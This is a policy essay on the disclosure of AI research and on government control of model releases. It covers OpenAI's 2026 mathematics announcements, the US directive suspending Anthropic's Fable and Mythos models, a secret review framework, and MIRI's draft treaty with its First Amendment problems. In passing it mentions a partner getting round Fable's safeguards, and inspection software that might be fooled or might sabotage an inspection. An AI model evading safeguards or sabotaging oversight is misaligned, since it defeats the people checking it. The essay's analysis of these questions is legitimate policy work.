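OpenAI's releases of mathematics in 2026 are easier to examine, because the company and its advisers gave reasons for them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. An unreleased model produced them, at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Mathematicians could check the ten proofs but could not tell how often the model failed.

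On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that OpenAI had put its model and millions of dollars of computing into such problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denied the accusation.

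After the criticism, OpenAI helped assemble an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). On 29 September the group objected to companies testing their closed models on hard research problems. It also advised them to publish their prompts and the models' reasoning, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

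OpenAI followed only part of this advice when it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. It disclosed that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), and summarised how the model reached ten of the results. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts. But thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes instructions from the prompt behind most of the results, so at least part of that prompt was public.

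Other mathematicians thought OpenAI had released too much. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. AGMAI objected that work on closed models could create a two-tier system in which companies advance faster than everyone else. Publishing more manuscripts would not solve that problem if only the company could use the model.

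### The Yang-Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI used a different release method for each of three fields, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It published its mathematical results directly. It released the computer science output and asked outside experts to write explanations of it. It let a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, decide when to release the physics material. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* quotes the company's aim of turning "raw research data into scientific understanding".

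The physics material included a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles, is mathematically sound. The model had produced a Yang-Mills proof on 9 September, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on the blog of Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit. OpenAI waited until 16 October to finish translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. The committee then kept the proof private because it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. AGMAI called for its immediate release.

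There was good reason to check, because on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had reported that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes solution did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thought the code contained a valid solution. His team could find the mismatch only because OpenAI had published both the code and the paper.

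In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee promised a full day's notice of any release. On 10 November it released about a million lines of Lean code but withheld the readable proof, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand". They gave no reason for this, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to derive similar documents from the code, Woit reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

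On 25 November, 11 weeks after the model produced the first proof, the committee released everything it had. Douglas and colleagues defended the delay. They had found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered was at first too weak to establish its claim, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit earlier work. They still favoured a short, fixed delay for such material, but conceded that the group applying the policy should not also set it. They wanted physicists to discuss the rules openly, preferably through a professional society, and promised that until then they would not delay further releases.

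Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had protected OpenAI's publicity from challenge. The company had announced a "completion of the Standard Model", the main theory of particle physics, but he found that the material lacked the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. He also disputed that the Yang-Mills proof solved the existence half of the official prize problem.

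The committee's checks found faults, but they do not justify keeping the proof private after OpenAI had announced its conclusions. The committee could have posted the manuscript with a warning that nobody had assessed it, as it eventually did. The delay would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had also waited to make its claims.

### Safety and commercial secrecy

The reasons OpenAI and the committee gave for the Yang-Mills delay were correctness, explanation and credit, not danger. OpenAI had commercial reasons to announce impressive results quickly, since it was competing with Anthropic and planning to sell shares to the public. It said it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, but it could still benefit from the publicity.

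In other cases companies give both safety and business reasons for withholding information. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI (2026) promised to stay open about its progress in using AI to improve AI, while protecting "security and proprietary information". Readers cannot tell from such statements which reason explains a particular omission.

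The details of a restriction can help show whether its motive is safety or competition. Microsoft's team said what it was withholding and why, and gave an outside body responsibility for access. The protein designs also had little obvious value to Microsoft's main business, so the safety explanation is believable. DeepMind's reported embargo applied to papers it considered strategic and lasted six months regardless of their content. A fixed period fits protecting a company's lead better than containing a danger, since a danger might last a week or many years.

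The water-plant model would be harder to judge. Its weights could help an attacker, but the company could also earn money by keeping them private and selling access, so it would have reason to withhold them whether or not it cared about safety. An outside reviewer could assess the danger by examining the weights, but would still not know whether the company would have released harmless ones.

Outsiders are in the weakest position when they do not know a paper exists. According to the Financial Times, one scientist said DeepMind had stopped research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competing models. If that is true, the company withheld information that would have helped the public judge the model's safety, and the public learned of this only because someone spoke to a reporter.

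## American government control of AI model releases

Until 2026 the American government let AI companies decide when to release a model and who could use it, much as they decide which papers to publish. That year it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models, and set up a review of new models under rules it has kept secret.

### Releasing a model and publishing a finding

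Readers of a published finding still have to put it to use themselves. Fouchier's readers would have needed a laboratory and years of training, and Morland's would have needed an industry. A model does much of that work for its users. Someone who could not understand the paper on the water-plant model might still get a working attack program by asking the model for one.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards or switch the model off. Published weights are the hardest kind of release to correct, because anyone who has them can run the model and share copies.

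Withdrawing a model does not by itself stop its makers from publishing what they have learned. When the government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company published its criticism of the decision the same day. But outside scientists need to run a model to check its maker's claims, so a government that controls access also affects what they can learn about the model.

### Export rules for model weights

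The first American proposals to control model releases concerned weights. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA compared the danger of open weights with the danger already posed by closed models and existing tools, and found too little evidence of extra risk to justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to be ready to act if the risk grew.

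In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that would require companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The terms were easier for close allies. The rule exempted published weights, and officials judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed the dangers. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since foreign governments could already obtain the better model.

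The exemption followed the usual principle that export controls do not cover published information. As a result, a company would need a licence to send a powerful model's private weights to one foreign partner, but not to publish them for the whole world. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, arguing that the rule would stifle innovation.

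### Executive Order 14409

The administration's view changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company first gave it only to selected partners. Officials drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government 90 days to study new models before release. Trump postponed the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Lawfare reported that opponents of the draft had feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice.

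Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role. It directs officials to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold for those tests. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

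The order told officials to design a voluntary framework for such models by 1 August. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Just Security pointed out that the order does not say what the 30 days are for. Press reports suggested officials wanted time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

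The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so a company that follows the whole process could wait much longer than a month to release it publicly.

The White House addressed fears of licensing in section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in the section on frontier models allows officials to make developers get a licence, permit or advance clearance before building or releasing a new model. This protects companies less than it appears to, because it only stops officials from basing a licensing scheme on that section. Section 5 preserves all of officials' existing legal powers, including export control, and denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

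The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that a major developer could refuse to take part in the review, and that the review could be too short to reveal a danger. Companies that did take part might face detailed questions about their training data and model design, and the government would hold sensitive information that hackers would want to steal.

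### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the general public, while Mythos went to a smaller group. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, as the rules on deemed exports allow.

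The government never published a full legal explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions only unspecified "national security authorities". The Commerce Department had no general rule in force for model weights after the 2025 rule was abandoned, which is probably why it wrote to one company. Export regulations let it tell an exporter that a particular transaction needs a licence, even if the item is not on a control list, when there is an unacceptable risk that certain users will get it. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* mentions that officials were concerned about military intelligence users in China and Russia, and the regulations have a provision about such users.

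If the department relied on that provision, it applied the rule very broadly. The provision concerns military intelligence bodies in a few countries, but the directive also applied to a British nurse and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Officials could reply that a company serving anonymous customers cannot tell which of them work for a foreign spy agency. They would also have had to defend the new claim that access to a model counts as an export.

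After Anthropic shut both models off for everybody, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. A company with such checks could have kept serving Americans, but the directive would then not have stopped an American criminal from using the same model. Export law let officials act quickly, but it restricted access by nationality when the danger they described came from misuse.

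### What the two sides claimed

The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users capabilities like those of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own AI models.

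Anthropic answered that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the directive, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. The company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers. None had found a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that someone probably would eventually, and said it relied on monitoring to detect and stop attacks.

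Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. The two sides agree that someone got round the safeguards, but disagree about how much this helped an attacker. A test comparing Fable with other models on the same tasks could have largely settled the question, but neither side published one. Outsiders had to decide whether to trust the company, which had a product to defend, or the government, which had not explained itself.

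More broadly, Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if one narrow weakness were enough to recall one with hundreds of millions of users. This argument is persuasive if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic believed, since no known safeguard stops every attempt to bypass it. It would be weaker if Fable's underlying abilities were much more dangerous than those of other public models, because the same weakness could then allow more harm. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and through a fair and open process based on technical facts.

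Some critics suspected that the directive stemmed from an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, and the two sides were fighting in court. There is no direct evidence that this dispute led to the directive. Two weeks after the directive, the administration also intervened in a launch by OpenAI, although it was on better terms with that company. It made a request of OpenAI rather than giving an order, as it had with Anthropic.

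### The open letter and the end of the controls

More than 30 people from industry and universities signed an open letter asking the administration to free the models. Kelley (2026) reported on 16 June, in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, that the signatories cited international competition and the need to repair weaknesses in computer networks.

Trump's own order supported the second reason, because it had directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Cutting off access to Fable and Mythos affected people who might defend such networks as well as people who might attack them. Whether the loss to defenders or to attackers mattered more depends on who had been using the models and for what, and only Anthropic had those records.

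On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to some trusted American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.

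Because of these promises, the directive's effects outlasted its 18 days. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it had agreed to consult officials about future models. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance requirement.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

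OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor, which probably made the request hard to refuse. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts needed to judge them.

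### The government's testers stop publishing

The government did employ some experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI tested models before release, usually by agreement with their developers, and published assessments of the models' capabilities. On 5 May the department announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May.

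In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre continued testing models for internal use. A White House spokeswoman did not directly address the halt, but said many agencies were working together on the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and were annoyed that the order gave others work CAISI already did.

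In this case the government withheld findings, but they were its own. CAISI's scientists are federal employees working on federal projects, so the constitutional presumption against prior restraint gives them little protection when their superiors decide not to issue a report. Officials did not have to classify the assessments or obtain an injunction. There could be a good reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of which model is best at breaking into computers could help an attacker choose one. But that would be a stronger reason to remove the sensitive parts than to stop every assessment.

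The reason reported in June was also temporary, since the order's main deadlines passed in early August and officials finished the framework on time. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described the centre as still not publishing its research, so the halt had lasted at least five months.

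By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. In April the White House had removed one director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned in July. Two former officials told AP that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would affect the centre's findings, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring it more money. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

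### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August and showed it to a select group of companies. It did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Nobody outside government and those companies can say exactly which models it covers, what the tests require, or what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

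A few details of the framework have become public. It concerns cooperation before release and expressly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the companies nor the government must publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. A source told Axios that the system depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

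The provision on open models limits what the framework can achieve. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful open model that, by the company's own account, still trailed Fable overall. The Trump administration had considered restricting American use of Chinese models, but officials who were worried about innovation defeated the proposals. American reviewers can ask Anthropic to delay a release, but they have no similar influence over Moonshot.

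Smaller American developers face a different problem. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so the large companies knew rules that their potential competitors did not. The university group with the water-plant model, for example, could ask the government whether the NSA would treat its model as covered, but could not read the terms of the review before deciding whether to volunteer.

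More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but around the end of October the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

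Officials have also asked companies to withhold models from a foreign government's testers. In September the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. A senior official described this as American policy for every new frontier model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a group of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access.

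### Is the framework a licensing system?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the government now licenses AI models in all but name. He made the argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in October for Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the Lawfare piece, listed what the public still did not know. In his view, officials set the standards, influence who gets early access and decide when a public launch can go ahead. Companies accept this because the Fable directive showed what might happen to one that refused.

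No known rule requires a company to get permission before it releases a model in the United States. A company could decline the review and launch its model, and the government would then have to find a legal power to stop it. But in June, the government found one within days. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the Fable ban might preview how the order would work.

The events of June and July support Conner's claim, since one company lost access to its own market and another waited for approval. The later evidence is weaker. The request about Britain and the limited release of Mythos 5.1 show that officials still influence who gets a model first, but not that a company must wait for permission before a public launch. Without the framework or a list of reviewed models, outsiders cannot tell whether companies comply out of fear or because they find the reviews useful.

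The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president giving early access to his own party's campaign, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company treated unfairly would have trouble proving it without knowing how officials had treated other companies.

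The administration's defenders can point out that the order is worded as voluntary and that early access is useful, because software makers need time to repair flaws that a new model can find. A few weeks' notice could protect hospitals and banks. The official who defended the request about Britain said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Altman, who had criticised the GPT-5.6 restrictions, called the review of Astra "productive" in September.

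The White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay confidential, TechRadar reported. This is reasonable for the test questions, because developers could train their models to score well or badly on questions they had seen, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA. It does not justify keeping secret how long a review may last or how a company can dispute the result.

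### The position in December 2026

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, create internal teams to check that the controls work, and use outside auditors. Trump called the accord self-policing. In October he also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

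Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These measures concern how companies supervise themselves and do not settle when the government may delay a model. The Commerce Department can still send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

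## Proposals to license or classify AI research

In 2026 American officials restricted or delayed models that companies had already built. Some AI safety researchers want governments to step in earlier, while scientists are still working out how to make models more capable. They propose licensing the training and release of powerful models, and classifying research to keep some methods secret.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has produced one of the most detailed plans. Its researchers fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. In November 2025, four of them published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. They want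 the United States and China to lead a coalition behind the treaty, but acknowledge that neither government is yet worried enough to sign.

### The draft agreement

The treaty would first ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval at the site. The upper limit is low by recent standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

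A limit on computation weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced that requirement about sevenfold in one step. Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must restrict research as well as computation.

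Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed;
- ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, or of evading the limits on computation;
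- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. That condition may be hard to apply because engineers often train specialised and general models in similar ways. A technique that a hospital group develops for reading scans might also make a chatbot cheaper to train.

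A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide what the four categories mean in practice. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited". Scientists could continue controlled research while their government monitored it and made it available to the division. Governments would have to prevent anyone in their territory from conducting prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it.

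The division could change these categories as the science changed. In an emergency, the organisation's director-general could extend the restrictions at once, but the extension would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore end an emergency extension by refusing to approve it, or block a decision to reopen a field even if every other member thought the research was safe.

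Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also think penalties may need to be severe, and in a footnote they raise the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

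### Prepublication review and automated screening

The draft treaty leaves open much of how governments would check on researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of the treaty's four authors, describes 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors inside AI companies and sting operations. It does not specify exactly which research governments should ban.

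Under two of the measures, AI companies and other researchers likely to produce restricted results would register their plans before starting controlled work and submit their results before publishing them. The inspecting authority would check each manuscript for prohibited research, perhaps with software that classifies documents. Other software would read an organisation's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, to keep trade secrets from human inspectors.

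Scher acknowledges that computer scientists would have to change their habits, since they often develop code in public. A group working in an open online repository may disclose its method months before it has a manuscript.

Inspectors would have trouble finding the experiments that produce new methods. Scher cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But a developer who wanted to use a new method in a large model would need a big data centre, where inspectors could compare the training code with known methods.

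He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. Governments would then have no human researchers to interview or turn into informants. The software that reviews code would also have to be competent, be hard to fool and not sabotage the inspection. He also warns that governments could use such measures for political repression or against legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted work by applying them badly.

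Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that violators will be caught.

Even a good classification official would have trouble judging a manuscript. Many training methods work in small experiments but fail in large models, so the researchers may not know how important their result is. They could find out with a large training run, but the treaty would restrict runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list.

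### A paper that cuts the cost of training

Suppose a university group finds a way to train general-purpose language models with a tenth of the usual computation. Under the treaty, anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If the new method worked at that scale, the chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The run would still need approval, but inspectors might never notice it.

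If the group had planned to study training costs, it would have registered the project and might have learned at once that it could not proceed. Suppose instead it was working on a weather model and found the saving by accident. The treaty requires each country to provide a secure way to report such discoveries. The national agency would pass the report to the Research Controls division.

The division would then ask whether the method would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed. A tenfold saving probably would, since it is larger than the saving from the transformer. A method that saved 20 percent would be harder to classify. It might look harmless by itself, but six such savings, if they could be combined, would cut the computation by nearly three quarters. The division would have to either let small improvements accumulate or treat routine engineering papers as dangerous.

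If the division classed the work as controlled, the group could continue the work and submit its manuscript for review. If the division classed it as prohibited, the group could not publish the method or teach it to students, and the university could not host further work on it.

The researchers could ask the division to clarify its rules or change a category. The articles on research give them no right to a hearing or independent appeal, and set no deadline for the division to answer. Only governments can use the dispute procedure in Article XI, under which a government must acknowledge a complaint about its compliance from another member within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Researchers could sue at home if national law allowed it, but their country would still be bound by the treaty.

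The treaty would also give the method to the two governments best able to use it. The Coalition Technical Body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Inspections of large data centres are supposed to stop either country from using prohibited methods. But if the treaty collapsed, both could already have unpublished techniques unknown to scientists elsewhere.

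### Research classification and the First Amendment

In the United States, a law banning the training-cost paper would probably be unconstitutional on current precedent. Mark and Scher reached a similar conclusion about classifying research in September 2025, two months before the draft treaty appeared. Aaron Scher's doubts are more credible because he works at MIRI and is the first author of the treaty paper, which gives him an interest in finding such a law workable.

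Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research, though courts might protect a company's work less. Classifying a result does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court to block publication. Enforcing a classification law against a private researcher would therefore be what Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to meet Justice Stewart's test of sure and immediate harm.

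In the 1979 hydrogen bomb case, the government could cite the destruction such weapons had already caused. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even the danger of human extinction.

The government would have an especially weak case against the training-cost paper. Before the paper could lead to harm, someone would have to read it, obtain chips, train a model and then misuse or lose control of that model. The government might also be unable to prove that the method worked in large models. Judge Warren accepted a less certain danger in the *Progressive* case, but his ruling does not bind other courts.

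Ratifying the treaty would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. Congress could instead punish authors after publication. Such a law would not be a prior restraint, but it would still single out speech by its subject. Courts usually allow that only if the law is narrowly drawn and serves a compelling interest.

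A trial could also spread the secret. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks for this reason and use internal discipline instead. That works for employees with security clearances, but officials cannot discipline an independent professor.

### Licensing the release of models

Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models is more likely to survive in court. They compare it to the approval of aircraft designs, medicines and nuclear reactors, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling or operating it. An AI developer would need approval at several stages, which could include training a model, publishing its weights and offering access online.

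Courts might treat the system as an "administrative" prior restraint, which is lawful if it has clear standards and safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review, as in *Freedman v. Maryland*. Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic in June 2026 probably would not have met these conditions.

The type of safety test required would also affect how strictly a court examined a licensing system. Mark and Scher think that requiring tests for behaviour such as seeking power could count as regulating conduct. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers, so the government might have to show that the requirement was narrow and served a compelling interest. They also acknowledge that a model's conduct and speech are hard to separate, and that training it to pass a safety test can change its answers on other subjects.

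Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) in support. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They infer that courts might also accept restrictions meant to prevent future harm from AI. But the Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently of those groups, and publishing model weights for everyone is closer to independent speech than to training a named terrorist group.

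*LLMs and SCOTUS*, a blog post on the constitutional case against AI regulation, argues more broadly that a language model's output is speech, so the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the *New York Times*. One reader replied that most proposed rules cover conduct, such as safety testing and the handling of personal data. This is persuasive for many rules but not all, since some safety tests judge a model by what it writes.

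The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI model weights are speech, so lawmakers could draft a licensing law that would be valid either way. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they too advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects them.

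This caution is useful in practice because, if a court struck down a badly drafted licensing law, companies could publish their weights before Congress passed a better one. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

### What existing statutes allow

Existing law gives the government some power over AI, but not enough for a full licensing system. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, broadly concluded that officials could not use current statutes to track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of advanced models.

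The table gives their 2024 estimates for six of the powers they considered. The last column shows how each power would apply to the university group's paper on training costs.

| Power | What it allows | Likelihood of use for AI, according to Bullock and colleagues | Effect on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Regulations | Licences for exports of goods, software and data | Already in use, likely to be used further | Normally exempt if the group is free to publish and intends to |
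| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence contracts, and demands for information from industry | Information powers in use, wider use reasonably likely | Officials might demand information but probably could not stop publication |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Sanctions during a declared emergency | Already in use, may be used further | The Berman Amendment protects finished publications |
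| Federal funding conditions | Rules attached to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely | Binding only if the group takes the money |
| Atomic Energy Act | A ban on disclosing nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation | Does not apply |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Seizure or closure of electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including servers | Unlikely | Might close a website but would not make the method secret |

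The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic two years later supported their estimate for that power. But most of these powers would do little to stop an independent researcher who had signed no restrictive contract from publishing a paper.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Defense Production Act is a sound basis for regulating AI. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, to make AI companies report their training, security and safety tests. Critics said the Act was meant to increase production rather than restrict it. Bullock and colleagues thought that objection legally dubious, while Mark and Scher think the Act too risky a basis for AI regulation. They are partly discussing different uses of the Act, which expressly lets officials collect information but does not clearly let them forbid a release.

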